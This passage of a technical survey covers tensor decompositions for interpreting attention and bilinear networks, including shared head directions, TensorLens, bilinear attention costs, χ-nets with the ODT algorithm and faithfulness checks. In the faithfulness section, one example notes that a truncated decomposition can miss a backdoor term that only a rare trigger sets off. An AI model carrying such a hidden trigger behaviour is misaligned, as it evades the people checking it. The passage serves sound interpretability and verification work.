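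Stacking the query-key matrices of all the heads in a layer gives a three-way tensor T, where Tₕᵢⱼ is the entry of head h's matrix for query dimension i and key dimension j. T has the same form as the weight tensor of a bilinear layer, with heads in place of outputs. The value-output matrices form a second tensor. The language model BERT-base has a width of 768 and 12 heads of dimension 64 in each layer. The query-key tensor of one layer therefore has about 7.1 million entries, which are computed from query and key matrices with 1.2 million weights in total.

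*Tucker Attention* (Klein, Kusch et al., 2026) calls rotary position embedding (RoPE) the dominant position encoding in modern language models. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and the two rotations combine into one, R, that depends only on the distance between the tokens. The score becomes xᵀW_Qᵀ R W_K y, so a head has a separate query-key matrix for every distance instead of a single one.

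### Two heads that share their directions

Suppose a model represents verb, noun and plural as three perpendicular feature directions in its tokens. In "the dogs near the tree run", "run" is a plural verb, "dogs" is a plural noun and "tree" is a singular noun. Two heads score earlier tokens by two kinds of match, a verb query with a noun key and a plural query with a plural key.

| | Verb–noun match | Plural–plural match | Score of "dogs" | Score of "tree" | Softmax weight on "dogs" |
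|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.95 |

Head 1 mostly looks for any noun, while head 2 is much more particular about number.

The first two columns of numbers are a CP decomposition of the stacked tensor. In general it has the form

score of head h = Σᵣ mₕᵣ (bᵣ·x)(cᵣ·y)

Each term is a pair of directions shared by all heads, bᵣ for the query token and cᵣ for the key token. The number mₕᵣ is the weight of pair r in head h. Here the two pairs are verb–noun and plural–plural, and the heads' weights are (2, 1) and (1, 3). The three k-ranks are all 2, so Kruskal's condition holds and no other two-term decomposition exists.

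These pairs need not be visible in the stored weights. Write v and p for the verb and plural strengths of the query token, and n′ and p′ for the noun and plural strengths of the key token. Head 1 could store the queries 2v + p and 2v − p and the keys ½(n′ + p′) and ½(n′ − p′). Their dot product is

½(2v + p)(n′ + p′) + ½(2v − p)(n′ − p′) = 2vn′ + pp′

which is the right score, although every stored direction mixes plural with something else.

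A Tucker decomposition would find the plane spanned by verb and plural on the query side and the plane spanned by noun and plural on the key side, but it would not identify the individual query-key pairs. It can also compress the head axis. If a third head had the mixture (3, 4), its matrix would be the sum of the other two, so two basic matrices would be enough for all three heads.

The hidden units of a bilinear layer are plausible candidates for its components, but the dimensions of an attention head are not. A standard attention layer is also an exact CP decomposition, with one term per query-key dimension, or 768 terms in BERT-base. But each term belongs to a single head, so all 64 terms of a head have the same mixture, with weight 1 on that head and 0 on the rest. The k-rank on the head axis is therefore 1, and the rotations that Cordonnier and colleagues describe produce infinitely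 many other decompositions. CP can identify individual query-key pairs only where heads share them in different proportions.

### Sharing directions to save parameters

Cordonnier and colleagues looked for such sharing in BERT-base. The query-key matrices of single heads were not low-rank on average, but about a third of the dimensions captured almost all of the product of all the heads' concatenated queries and keys. This evidence is indirect because that product is the sum of the 12 heads' matrices, and contributions from different heads can cancel.

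Their collaborative attention shares one set of query directions and one set of key directions across all heads, and each head learns its own mixing vector, as in the two-head example. One can train a model this way from the start or convert a trained model by fitting a CP decomposition to its stacked tensor. The conversion is exact if the number of shared dimensions is at least the original total.

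Cordonnier and colleagues report that sharing query and key dimensions across heads reduced the query and key matrices to a quarter of their size with the same accuracy and speed. In translation models trained from scratch, it removed 35% of the attention layers' parameters. Sharing does not reduce the arithmetic to the same extent, because every head computes its dot product over all the shared dimensions. With 256 shared dimensions instead of 768 separate ones, the layer needed 1.7 times as many operations, though it ran at about the same speed. They suggested that several heads might respond to the same things, such as the verb of a sentence, but they measured accuracy, size and speed, not what the shared directions represented.

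*TensorLLM* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compresses trained models without further training. It stacks each head's query, key, value and output matrices into a tensor, then fits a Tucker decomposition in which all heads share the factor matrices but each has its own core. The paper applies this method to one layer at a time in RoBERTa, GPT-J and LLaMA 2, using four question-answering and classification datasets.

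Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was from 51.8% to 68.8%, for GPT-J on questions about facts from Wikidata, with the layer's attention weights compressed 47-fold. The highest compression was 247-fold, also for GPT-J, on another dataset where its accuracy rose from 19.6% to 20.2%.

These results come from compressing a single layer, and Gu and colleagues found that each dataset needed its own settings for the best result. The model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer more probability, rose in 4 of the 12 cases. For LLaMA 2 on one dataset, it rose from 3.15 to 9.80 while accuracy improved by two percentage points. Gu and colleagues conjecture that heads keep information relevant to reasoning in a shared subspace, but they do not interpret the factors.

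These particular factors may also not be interpretable. The method stacks the four matrices separately rather than their products, so it lines up the first query dimensions of all the heads. This alignment is arbitrary, because rotating one head's queries and keys would change the tensor and its factors without changing any score.

Klein and colleagues avoid this by stacking the products. They can then describe several common kinds of attention by their Tucker ranks, the numbers of independent directions along each axis. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Multi-head latent attention compresses each token to a short vector, then computes every head's keys and values from it. Both are special cases of a Tucker decomposition, as is the standard layer, but neither compresses the head axis. The table shows the largest ranks that the query-key tensor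 can have in GPT-2-sized models trained from scratch, with each model's size and performance.

| Attention type | Ranks (head, query, key) | Attention weights | Validation loss | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12, 768, 768 | 56.6 MB | 2.861 | 48.2% |
| Grouped-query, 2 key heads | 12, 768, 128 | 33.0 MB | 2.869 | 47.2% |
| Latent | 12, 128, 128 | 26.0 MB | 2.937 | 46.3% |
| Tucker | 8, 128, 128 | 15.7 MB | 2.868 | 47.8% |
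| Tucker | 8, 64, 64 | 6.3 MB | 2.950 | 46.5% |

The larger Tucker model nearly matches standard attention with 28% of the weights. The smaller one uses one-ninth as many weights as standard attention, and its loss is 0.089 higher.

In a model with a billion parameters, Tucker attention with ranks of 32, 128 and 128 used 33.5 MB of attention weights and reached a loss of 2.65, while grouped-query attention used 168 MB and reached 2.61. Klein and colleagues ran each of these larger models only once. The model had 32 heads, so a head rank of 32 gave no compression across heads, and all the savings came from the other two ranks. In vision models too, lowering the query and key ranks worked better than making the head rank very low. Heads therefore seem to share subspaces more than they duplicate one another.

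Klein and colleagues use singular values to find how many directions each axis needs. This helps in choosing the ranks but doesn't show what the directions mean. The survey by Tarasov and colleagues covers three substantive interpretability works, none of which assigns meanings to directions shared across heads. They also warn that the factors of an attention tensor do not automatically correspond to topics or grammatical roles.

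### What singular vectors of a single head mean

Researchers have read more meaning from one head at a time. The SVD of a query-key matrix turns the score into a sum:

score = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ·x)(vᵢ·y)

Each term is large when the query token contains the direction uᵢ and the key token contains vᵢ. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) reviews earlier studies that used these terms. Merullo and colleagues found that layers pass information to each other through small subspaces defined by heads' singular vectors. Ahmad and colleagues found that one head can carry out several independent computations, which can be strengthened or suppressed along individual singular directions. Pan and colleagues treated each pair of singular vectors in vision transformers as a pair of interacting features.

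It isn't obvious why this should work, because singular vectors have to be perpendicular to each other and a model's features usually don't. Franco and colleagues studied this in a small model that learns its features and an attention head together. They first gave the model 20 features in 10 dimensions and trained the head to attend when the query token contained one particular feature and the key token contained another. The trained head had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features.

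With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, all 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the specified strengths. During training, the features that the head used became perpendicular to the others, which reduces interference.

For a single pair of features, Franco and colleagues proved what the trained matrix looks like. It has rank one, and its query-side singular vector is proportional to

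(XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁

where x₁ is the feature to detect and the columns of X are all the features that can appear in the query token. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector points exactly along x₁. Otherwise it tilts away from the features that overlap with x₁. If the only features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector for the first is proportional to (1, −0.75), just like the adversarial mask for the same two directions, and its cosine similarity with the feature it detects is only 0.8. So a singular vector tells us which direction the head tests for, and this can differ from the direction in which the model stores the feature.

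In a real model nobody knows the true features, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If singular vectors match features, and a token contains only a few features, then only a few terms of the sum should account for any one score. They call this sparse attention decomposition and report evidence of it in GPT-2 and Pythia. This evidence supports alignment but does not identify any feature. The small model was also a favourable case, because its 40 relevant features fit into 50 dimensions without overlapping. A head of dimension 64 has at most 64 nonzero singular values, so several hundred feature pairs can't each have their own singular pair.

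### What softmax prevents

The decomposition of a score is exact, but a score is only an intermediate result. The weight on token j is

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

where sⱼ is its score and the sum covers all the tokens that the head can attend to.

The ratio of two attention weights is exp(sᵢ − sⱼ), so the terms of the score explain exactly how much more attention one token gets than another. In the example, head 2 gives "dogs" about 20 times the weight of "tree". The verb–noun match adds 1 to both scores and cancels, so the plural match accounts for the whole difference.

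Softmax makes each weight depend on every other token. If the sentence also contained "cats", with the same score as "dogs", the weight of "dogs" in head 2 would fall from 0.95 to 0.49, even though "dogs" and "run" had not changed. Softmax also turns sums in the score into products in the weight, because exp(a + b) = exp(a)exp(b). We therefore can't expand the layer into a fixed sum over direction pairs and combine that sum with the value-output tensor, let alone with the next layer. We can either accept coefficients that change with the input or replace softmax.

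### A tensor for each input

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) applies the first approach to the whole transformer at once. It computes all the attention weights for one input and then holds them fixed, which makes each attention layer a linear map. It also fixes the scale factors in normalization layers, since these depend on the input too. For an activation function φ, it writes φ(z) as (φ(z)/z) · z and holds the ratio fixed, much like the earlier method of freezing the output of a Swish gate.

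Attention mixes tokens, while MLP layers mix the dimensions within a token, so representing both requires a fourth-order tensor rather than a single token-by-token matrix. Its entries link each dimension of each input token to each dimension of each output token. Multiplying the layers' tensors together gives one for the whole model. For 128 tokens and a width of 768, this tensor would have about 9.7 billion entries, so Atad and colleagues usually condense it to one number for each pair of tokens.

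To test whether these numbers identify the important tokens, they masked the highest-ranked ones first, up to 30% of the input, and measured how far the model's final representation moved. Their best version scored over 0.82 on an image model (higher is better), while none of the eight existing ways of combining attention maps reached 0.6. On BERT, it scored 0.158 and the existing methods all scored below 0.09. On three language models that predict the next token, the method came first or second, but the results were less conclusive.

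The tensor reproduces the model's output for the input it was computed from, but it does not necessarily predict how the output changes when the input changes. For example, at x = 3 the method would write f(x) = x² as 3 · x, with one factor frozen at 3, which correctly gives 9. At x = 3.1 the frozen version gives 9.3, while the true value is 9.61, because the slope of x² at 3 is 6, not 3.

Atad and colleagues prove an upper bound on this kind of error. If the input changes by ε, the error is at most the size of the tensor times the size of ε, plus the actual change in the model's output. This bound is weak because predicting no change in the output would give an error equal to the second term alone.

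Their other experiment is better evidence that the tensor captures something general. They averaged the tensors of three examples of a relation, such as the one between an occupation and its usual workplace, and used the average to predict the model's answers for new examples. In Pythia-1B, this was more accurate on most relations than an earlier method designed for the same purpose, though on some relations both methods were close to guessing.

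The method needs a lot of memory, and Atad and colleagues tested it only on models with up to about a billion parameters. Each input produces a new tensor, which requires running the model, so this is not weight-based interpretability. The method is better suited to explaining particular outputs than what a layer does in general.

### Bilinear attention

The other course is to train a model without softmax. *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* describes bilinear attention, in which each head computes two scores for every pair of tokens, from two separate sets of queries and keys, and multiplies them. If M and M′ are the two query-key matrices, the output for token m is

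outputₘ = Σₙ (xₘᵀMxₙ)(xₘᵀM′xₙ) W_O W_V xₙ

where n runs over the tokens it can attend to. An even simpler version uses the same matrix twice and so squares the score.

Each term contains xₘ twice and xₙ three times, so the output is a polynomial of degree five, and doubling every token's vector multiplies the output by 32. The full weight tensor has six axes, one for the output and five for the inputs. It is impractical to write out, but it is exactly the product of a few matrices and does not depend on the input.

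Using the two heads from the earlier example as the two scores of one bilinear head shows how this differs from softmax. Let a be the strength of the verb–noun match and b that of the plural–plural match. The attention weight is then

(2a + b)(a + 3b) = 2a² + 7ab + 3b²

"Dogs" has a = b = 1 and gets a weight of 12, while "tree" has a = 1 and b = 0 and gets 2. The coefficient 7 measures how strongly the two matches reinforce each other in any sentence, and adding "cats" would not affect the weight of "dogs". However, the weights no longer sum to one and can be negative. If the model represented singular as the opposite of plural, "tree" would have b = −1 and a weight of 1 · (−2) = −2, so the head would subtract the content of "tree".

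### When bilinear attention is cheaper

Softmax attention compares every token with every other. For n tokens and a head dimension of d, computing one head's scores takes a number of operations proportional to n²d, and so does applying the weights to the values (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026, *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*). Together, the two steps take about 2n²d multiplications.

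Bilinear attention allows a different order of calculation. If q and q′ are the two queries of token m, and k and k′ the two keys of token n, then

(q·k)(q′·k′) = Σᵢⱼ (qᵢq′ⱼ)(kᵢk′ⱼ)

The right-hand side is a single dot product between two longer vectors, φₘ, which lists all d² products of query entries, and ψₙ, which does the same for the keys. Writing vₙ for the value of token n, we can move the brackets:

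Σₙ (φₘ·ψₙ)vₙ = (Σₙ vₙψₙᵀ)φₘ

The new bracket does not involve token m. It is a table with d rows and d² columns, and a model that reads from left to right can keep it as a running sum. Adding a token to the table takes d³ multiplications, and so does using the table for a query. The total for n tokens is about 2nd³, which grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The two amounts of compute are equal when 2n²d = 2nd³, or n = d². For a head dimension of 128, bilinear attention therefore takes less compute above 16,384 tokens. *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* gives about 1,600 tokens for this head dimension, but that would be right only for a head dimension of 40.

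| Tokens | Softmax attention | Reordered bilinear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.66 billion | 6.7 billion |
| 16,384 | 69 billion | 69 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 256 trillion | 4.2 trillion |

The reordered calculation takes about ten times as many multiplications as softmax attention at 1,600 tokens, but about 61 times fewer at a million. These counts assume that every token attends to every other. In models that predict the next token, tokens don't attend to later ones. If the software skipped this unused half of the pairs, the length at which both calculations take the same number of multiplications would rise to about 32,800 tokens. Real running times also depend on how well the software uses the hardware.

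The reordered calculation can also save memory. To avoid repeating work, a softmax model stores a key and a value for each earlier token, which at this size is 256 numbers per token in each head. The table always has 128³ entries, about 2.1 million, so it takes less space once the text is longer than 8,192 tokens.

The same algebra limits which attention patterns a bilinear head of dimension d can produce. The table of weights between all pairs of tokens is the product of a matrix with d² columns and a matrix with d² rows, so its rank can't exceed d². With softmax, the rank can be as large as the number of tokens. For example, if every token attends only to itself, the table is an identity matrix, which has full rank. A bilinear head of dimension 128 therefore can't produce this pattern exactly for more than 16,384 tokens. The limit has no effect on shorter texts. In causal models, it applies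 to the weights before the model masks those on later tokens, because masking can raise the rank.

A model without softmax may still not be fully decomposable. *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* describes language models with bilinear attention that needed only slightly more training data than softmax models. These models rescale each query and key to a standard length, which involves dividing by a quantity that depends on the input. Their attention is therefore not a pure polynomial, and the author concedes that a small part of each model is not a tensor network.

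## Can all layers of a deep network be decomposed together?

Bilinear layers and bilinear attention each have an exact weight tensor, but a deep network feeds each layer's output into the next, so later layers multiply products that earlier layers computed. Suppose a first layer computes h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₃², and a second layer multiplies the two. The output is x₁x₂x₃², which has degree 4. Each additional bilinear layer can double the degree, so L layers compute a polynomial of degree up to 2^L.

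The weight tensor of the whole network needs one axis for the output and one for each factor in the product. The table applies this to a network with 256 dimensions, ten outputs and two square matrices per layer.

| Layers | Degree | Weights in the layers | Entries in the full tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 131,072 | 655,360 |
| 2 | 4 | 262,144 | 43 billion |
| 3 | 8 | 393,216 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
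| 4 | 16 | 524,288 | 3.4 × 10³⁹ |

Symmetry doesn't help nearly enough, because three layers still produce about 510 trillion distinct products of eight inputs for each output. The degree grows even faster in transformers, where bilinear attention multiplies it by five. A block with bilinear attention and a bilinear MLP multiplies it by ten, so twelve such blocks reach a degree of one trillion.

### The layers as a tree

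The layers already store this tensor in compressed form, so there is no need to write it out. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) uses this compressed form in an architecture called a χ-net, with a linear embedding, a stack of bilinear layers and a linear unembedding.

Each bilinear layer uses its input vector twice. If we draw the two copies separately, a deep network becomes a tree-shaped tensor network. With three layers, the tree has the top layer above two copies of the second layer, four copies of the first, and eight copies of the input. The copies on each level are identical, so we need to store only one of them. Storage therefore grows in proportion to depth, while the number of input axes doubles with every layer.

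An ordinary Tucker decomposition would not work at this scale, because the core for a tensor with a thousand axes has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries even if each axis keeps only two directions. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025) presents tree-shaped decompositions as the solution, since each node combines only a few axes at a time.

A three-layer network built this way could express only terms of degree eight, but real problems often depend on lower-degree terms. Dooms and colleagues therefore append a constant 1 to the input, as one does for biases. Some factors in a product can then be the constant, so the network can express terms of every degree up to eight.

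### Ranking directions across the whole network

Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between any two layers doesn't change the network's output. This is the same freedom that leaves the factors of a Tucker decomposition undetermined. Dooms and colleagues use it to choose, at every connection between layers, a set of perpendicular directions sorted by importance. Their algorithm, ODT, has three steps: orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation.

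A two-layer network is enough to follow the steps:

h₁ = 10x₁², h₂ = x₂²
y = 0.001h₁² + h₂²

An SVD of the first layer alone gives the singular values 10 and 1, so it ranks h₁ far above h₂. But substituting the first line into the second gives y = 0.1x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, where the term from h₁ has the smaller coefficient.

**Orthogonalisation** starts at the input and works upwards. It flattens a layer's tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then splits that matrix into a small square matrix R and a matrix Q whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. The layer keeps Q, and the next layer absorbs R. Since the next layer reads its input twice, it absorbs R twice. In the example, the first layer becomes g₁ = x₁² and g₂ = x₂², and the factor 10 moves up and enters as 100:

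y = 0.1g₁² + g₂²

When the process reaches the top, only the unembedding still contains any differences of scale.

**Diagonalisation** goes back down from the output. For an ordinary matrix M, the Gram matrix MᵀM measures how strongly M responds to each direction, because vᵀMᵀMv is the squared length of Mv. At a connection inside the network, M would be everything except the part below that connection, which is far too large to build. But the orthogonalised layers cancel when multiplied by their own transposes, so each Gram matrix G follows from the one above it, G′:

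Gⱼₖ = Σₗₘₙ Fₗⱼₙ G′ₗₘ Fₘₖₙ

Here F is the tensor of the layer between the two connections. G has only as many rows as the layer has dimensions. Its eigenvectors are the ranked directions, and each eigenvalue is the square of that direction's singular value. In the example, G has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal, so the singular values are 0.1 and 1, and g₂ correctly comes first.

**Truncation** keeps the top few eigenvectors at each connection and folds them into the neighbouring layers, which become smaller.

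The layer-by-layer SVD went wrong because it used only one layer's weights. A direction can have large weights in one layer and matter little if the later layers hardly use it. ODT accounts for the layers on both sides, because orthogonalisation carries up the scale of the layers below and the Gram matrix contains all the layers above. It also produces one list of directions per connection, shared by all outputs, instead of a separate list for each output.

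"Importance" here means the contribution to the size of the tensor (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). This measure treats all input directions alike, whether or not real images contain them. Dooms and colleagues say they are working on including the dataset in the decomposition.

There is a second gap between the tensor and the function. In a single layer, symmetrising the tensor removes everything that has no effect on the output. For a deep network, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that full symmetrisation would require building the whole tensor and would destroy the tree, so they symmetrise each layer separately. That can leave something behind. Consider a network whose first layer computes x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₁x₃ and x₂x₄, and whose second layer computes

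y = (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) − (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄)

The output is zero for every input. But the two products group the inputs differently, so they occupy different entries of the tree's tensor and don't cancel there. ODT would return four equally important directions even though the network always outputs zero. A trained network is unlikely to be this extreme, but it could contain some of the same redundancy, and the singular values wouldn't show it.

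### Cost and error

The running time of ODT is O(L·h⁴) for L layers of width h, so it grows linearly with depth. At a width of 256, h⁴ is about 4.3 billion, which is little work for a modern computer. Dooms and colleagues point out that memory is the tighter limit, because the algorithm needs each layer's full tensor. At a width of 4,096, one tensor has 69 billion entries and takes up about 275 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

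Truncation comes with a guarantee, which they adapt from a similar result for the hierarchical SVD. Let T be the network's tensor and T′ the truncated one. If the discarded directions at every connection account for at most a fraction ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of the sum of the eigenvalues there, then

‖T − T′‖ ≤ ε‖T‖

(They write the condition with squared eigenvalues, which is too weak. A hundred eigenvalues of 0.01 next to a single 1 make up half the sum, but only 1% of the sum of squares.)

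The denominator counts the connections in the unfolded tree. With three layers there are 15, so to keep the error to at most 10%, each connection can lose up to 0.067% of its total. With twelve layers there are 8,191, and the limit falls to 0.00012%. The guarantee becomes stricter as networks get deeper, though actual errors may be much smaller.

It also concerns the weights, not the loss. For a three-layer network, the change in the output can be as large as ‖T − T′‖ times the eighth power of the input's length, so doubling that length multiplies the possible error by 256. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work, so for now the only way to find out how much a truncation harms the network is to run the truncated network on data.

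### Three layers reading house numbers

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 digits cropped from Google Street View photographs of house numbers. They converted the images to greyscale, added random noise and trained a χ-net with three bilinear layers and 256 dimensions. It reached about 85% accuracy, roughly two percentage points below a ReLU network of the same depth.

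The researchers could remove about 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. The loss dipped oddly at around 90%. They suggest that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations, and that removing only part of the tail upsets a balance, but they say they are uncertain.

The results differ greatly from those of a layer-by-layer SVD. The table gives the effective dimension at each connection, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the weight.

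| Connection | SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| layer 3 to unembedding | 229.2 | 5.7 |

None of the layers is low-rank by itself. The simple structure appears only when the directions are ranked for the network as a whole.

Much of this simplicity comes from the appended constant. ODT kept the constant as a separate direction, although it wasn't set up to do so, and products with the constant made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices in the first two layers. The constant is 1, and multiplying a value by 1 doesn't change it, so these layers mostly compute weighted sums. With the constant excluded, the effective dimension was about 14 at every connection, which Dooms and colleagues think reflects the complexity of the dataset.

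Because the first two layers are nearly linear, the researchers could trace directions from the third layer directly back to the pixels. They computed the third layer's eigenvectors for each digit, as Pearce and colleagues had done for single-layer networks. The top eigenvectors looked like typical examples of the digits, and the second often showed the digit's most distinctive stroke. Negative eigenvectors tended to show a stroke that would turn the digit into another, such as the one that closes the top of a 5 and makes it look like a 9. In one image, a 3 looked so much like a 9 that a feature for 9 had the largest positive effect of any feature. But a long tail of negative features lowered the score for 9, and the network narrowly classified the image as a 3.

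### How much multiplication was there to explain?

If the first two layers only pass on weighted sums, the third layer does all the multiplying and the network is quadratic. In the unfolded tree, two of the eight copies of the input would carry pixels and the other six would supply the constant. One level up, two of the four copies would carry information from the image, and at the third layer both copies would. This is consistent with the effective dimension rising from 2.1 to 3.3 and then 13.3.

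A linear model reached only 23% accuracy on this dataset, one bilinear layer reached 83.8%, and three layers reached 85.4%. So one round of multiplication is nearly enough for this task. The figures also suggest that the three-layer network mostly did not use the degree-eight terms available to it.

This is a real discovery about the network, made from its weights, and a layer-by-layer SVD missed it. But it is weak support for the claim that tensor methods explain multiplicative interactions in deep networks. The three-layer network was readable largely because it behaved like a one-layer network, which eigendecomposition could already handle. We can't tell from this experiment whether people could follow a network that really multiplies products of products. Dooms and colleagues expect complex interactions across many layers to be harder to interpret.

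Even the near-linearity describes only the weights. The constant is always 1, while the other activations vary, so the remaining 10% of an interaction matrix could affect some images more than its size suggests. Dooms and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would be to delete the true products from the first two layers and measure the accuracy of the remaining network. They also trained with strong weight decay, which may have favoured simple solutions.

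### Residual connections

χ-nets lack two parts that every transformer has. The easier one is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Since xₖ = xₖ · 1, the appended constant can turn this path into a few more entries of the layer's tensor, one for each dimension paired with the constant. CompInterp, an online tutorial by the researchers behind χ-nets, describes another option, which is to keep the two paths as separate tensor networks with the same outputs and treat the layer as their sum. Both are exact.

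### Normalisation

The harder part is normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. RMSNorm, a common form, divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. This operation isn't a polynomial, so it has no weight tensor.

Leaving out normalization makes training unstable. As CompInterp explains, the output of a bilinear layer can grow with the square of its input. A vector of length 2 can become 4 after one layer, 16 after two and 256 after three, while one of length ½ can shrink to 1/256. Dividing by an average over many examples adjusts the overall scale, but it doesn't help when the examples vary a lot in length. Deep stacks of such layers therefore need a separate scale factor for every input, which the algebra can't absorb.

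Researchers have found partial solutions. Dooms and colleagues normalised by an average over many examples. This average is fixed after training, so they folded it into the neighbouring matrix, which kept the tensor exact. The method worked for networks of up to four layers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with bilinear attention and only 2.9 million parameters. They normalised only once, just before the unembedding, so everything before that point is a pure polynomial. To normalise, they divided the activations of the whole sequence by a single number calculated from the first token.

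The author of *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, who kept RMSNorm in models of about 500 million parameters, says in the comments that it can be treated as a tensor network too, but doesn't give the argument there. For bilinear MLP layers, the algebra suggests how this might work. Let s be the scale factor of x. The layer receives x/s twice, so with the residual connection the result is

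x + B(x, x)/s² = (s²x + B(x, x))/s²

The square root is gone because s² is the average of the squared entries. The bracket on the right is a polynomial, and the next normalisation cancels the common factor 1/s² before the vector reaches the next layer. The polynomial has a higher degree as a result, in this case three instead of two. Bilinear attention would need another argument, because each earlier token's vector enters three times, which gives a factor of 1/s³ that still contains a square root and differs from token to token.

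It may also be possible to train with normalisation and remove it afterwards. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) did this for GPT-2 models up to GPT-2 XL, the largest, by removing one normalisation layer at a time during fine-tuning. A common method for estimating each component's direct contribution to the output had an error of 50% in the original models and 0% in the new ones. Another method, attribution patching, did not improve, although researchers had expected it to. GPT-2 has ordinary MLP layers, whose output grows roughly in proportion to their input. The output of a bilinear layer grows with the square of its input, so removing normalisation from a bilinear model could well be more difficult.

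### An attempt to list the terms

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried a more direct approach to language models in 2022 but never published most of the work. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt described it in a podcast in January 2026. Greenblatt studied how small models with two to four layers predict whether the next word is "is" or "was". He rewrote each model as a sum in which first-order terms describe how single words affect the prediction, second-order terms describe how pairs of words affect it, and so on.

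The number of terms grows very quickly in such an expansion, even in a stack of bilinear layers without attention. With residual connections, two layers B₁ and B₂ give

x + B₁(x, x) + B₂(x, x) + 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) + B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x))

Two layers give five terms, three give 20, four give 230, and six give about 359 million. The individual terms also grow. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a table of all pairs has about 17 million entries, and a table of all combinations of five has about 10¹⁸. Greenblatt recalls that the calculations became very hard to run efficiently at the fifth order, and that the team spent a lot of its effort on infrastructure.

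The parts Greenblatt could read were also complicated. The models used many small heuristics, such as giving more weight to capitalised words, and second-order terms corrected the sums from the first-order terms. He called the whole thing "a huge mess" and saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

Greenblatt says that Redwood's method worked better on what he calls "polynomial language models" than on ordinary networks, and that he got moderately far with them. In the comments on *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, the author assumed that Redwood had worked only on ordinary networks, but expected the same explosion of terms in tensor transformers. So a decomposable architecture made the expansion easier, but the result was still long.

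ODT avoids the computational half of this problem because it never lists the terms. But it can't shorten a long list of heuristics, and it gives a compact description only if a few directions dominate, as they did for house numbers. Greenblatt deliberately picked a behaviour that matters a lot to the model's loss, rather than one that looked easy to explain, and found a long tail of mechanisms. If that is typical of language, the singular values of a language model would fall off slowly, and truncating them would remove much of what the model has learned. Greenblatt also doubts that such terms are the right units to look for, calling them "not native to the way that models work".

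## How can a decomposition be checked against the network?

An exact decomposition computes the same function as the network by construction. Researchers lose this guarantee when they truncate the decomposition, fit a CP decomposition with too few terms, or approximate a gate. They then have to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. They can compare outputs on a dataset, the stored weights, or the two functions on all possible inputs, and a decomposition can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

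Suppose a layer computes

y = x₁² + 4x₂x₃

and no example in the dataset has both x₂ and x₃ different from zero. The eigenvalues of the interaction matrix are 1, 2 and −2. An analyst who keeps only the eigenvector that matters on the data gets x₁², which matches the layer on every example. For the input (0, 1, 1), however, the layer outputs 4 and the truncated version outputs 0. The missing term could be a harmless leftover from training, or a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off. An analyst who keeps the largest eigenvalues instead gets 4x₂x₃, which is most of the weights but outputs zero on the whole dataset.

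Comparing stored weights directly is too strict a test, because a layer can compute x₁x₂ as one product or as a difference of two squares. Even reordering the hidden units changes the matrices without changing what the layer computes.

### Agreement on data

Trained networks show the same gap between seen and unseen inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They used an SVD to reduce the queries and keys of the second attention layer to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns from training, the simplified model matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

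Friedman and colleagues also made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token. This simplification erred in the opposite direction, doing slightly better than the original model on strings nested more deeply than any in training. They also found gaps between simplified and original models when models trained on Java code were tested on other programming languages, and the gaps were larger for some kinds of prediction than others. The accuracy figures for truncated bilinear classifiers also come from tests on familiar data, so they don't rule out such gaps.

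A replacement can also match the layer's outputs but compute them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input using sparse features. The layer computed the absolute value of each input. The transcoder normally found the correct solution, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But when one particular input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature just for that input, although the layer treated it like any other. Penalising differences between the slopes of the transcoder and the layer, as well as between their outputs, removed the false feature. Olah describes the note as very preliminary.

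### Agreement on all inputs

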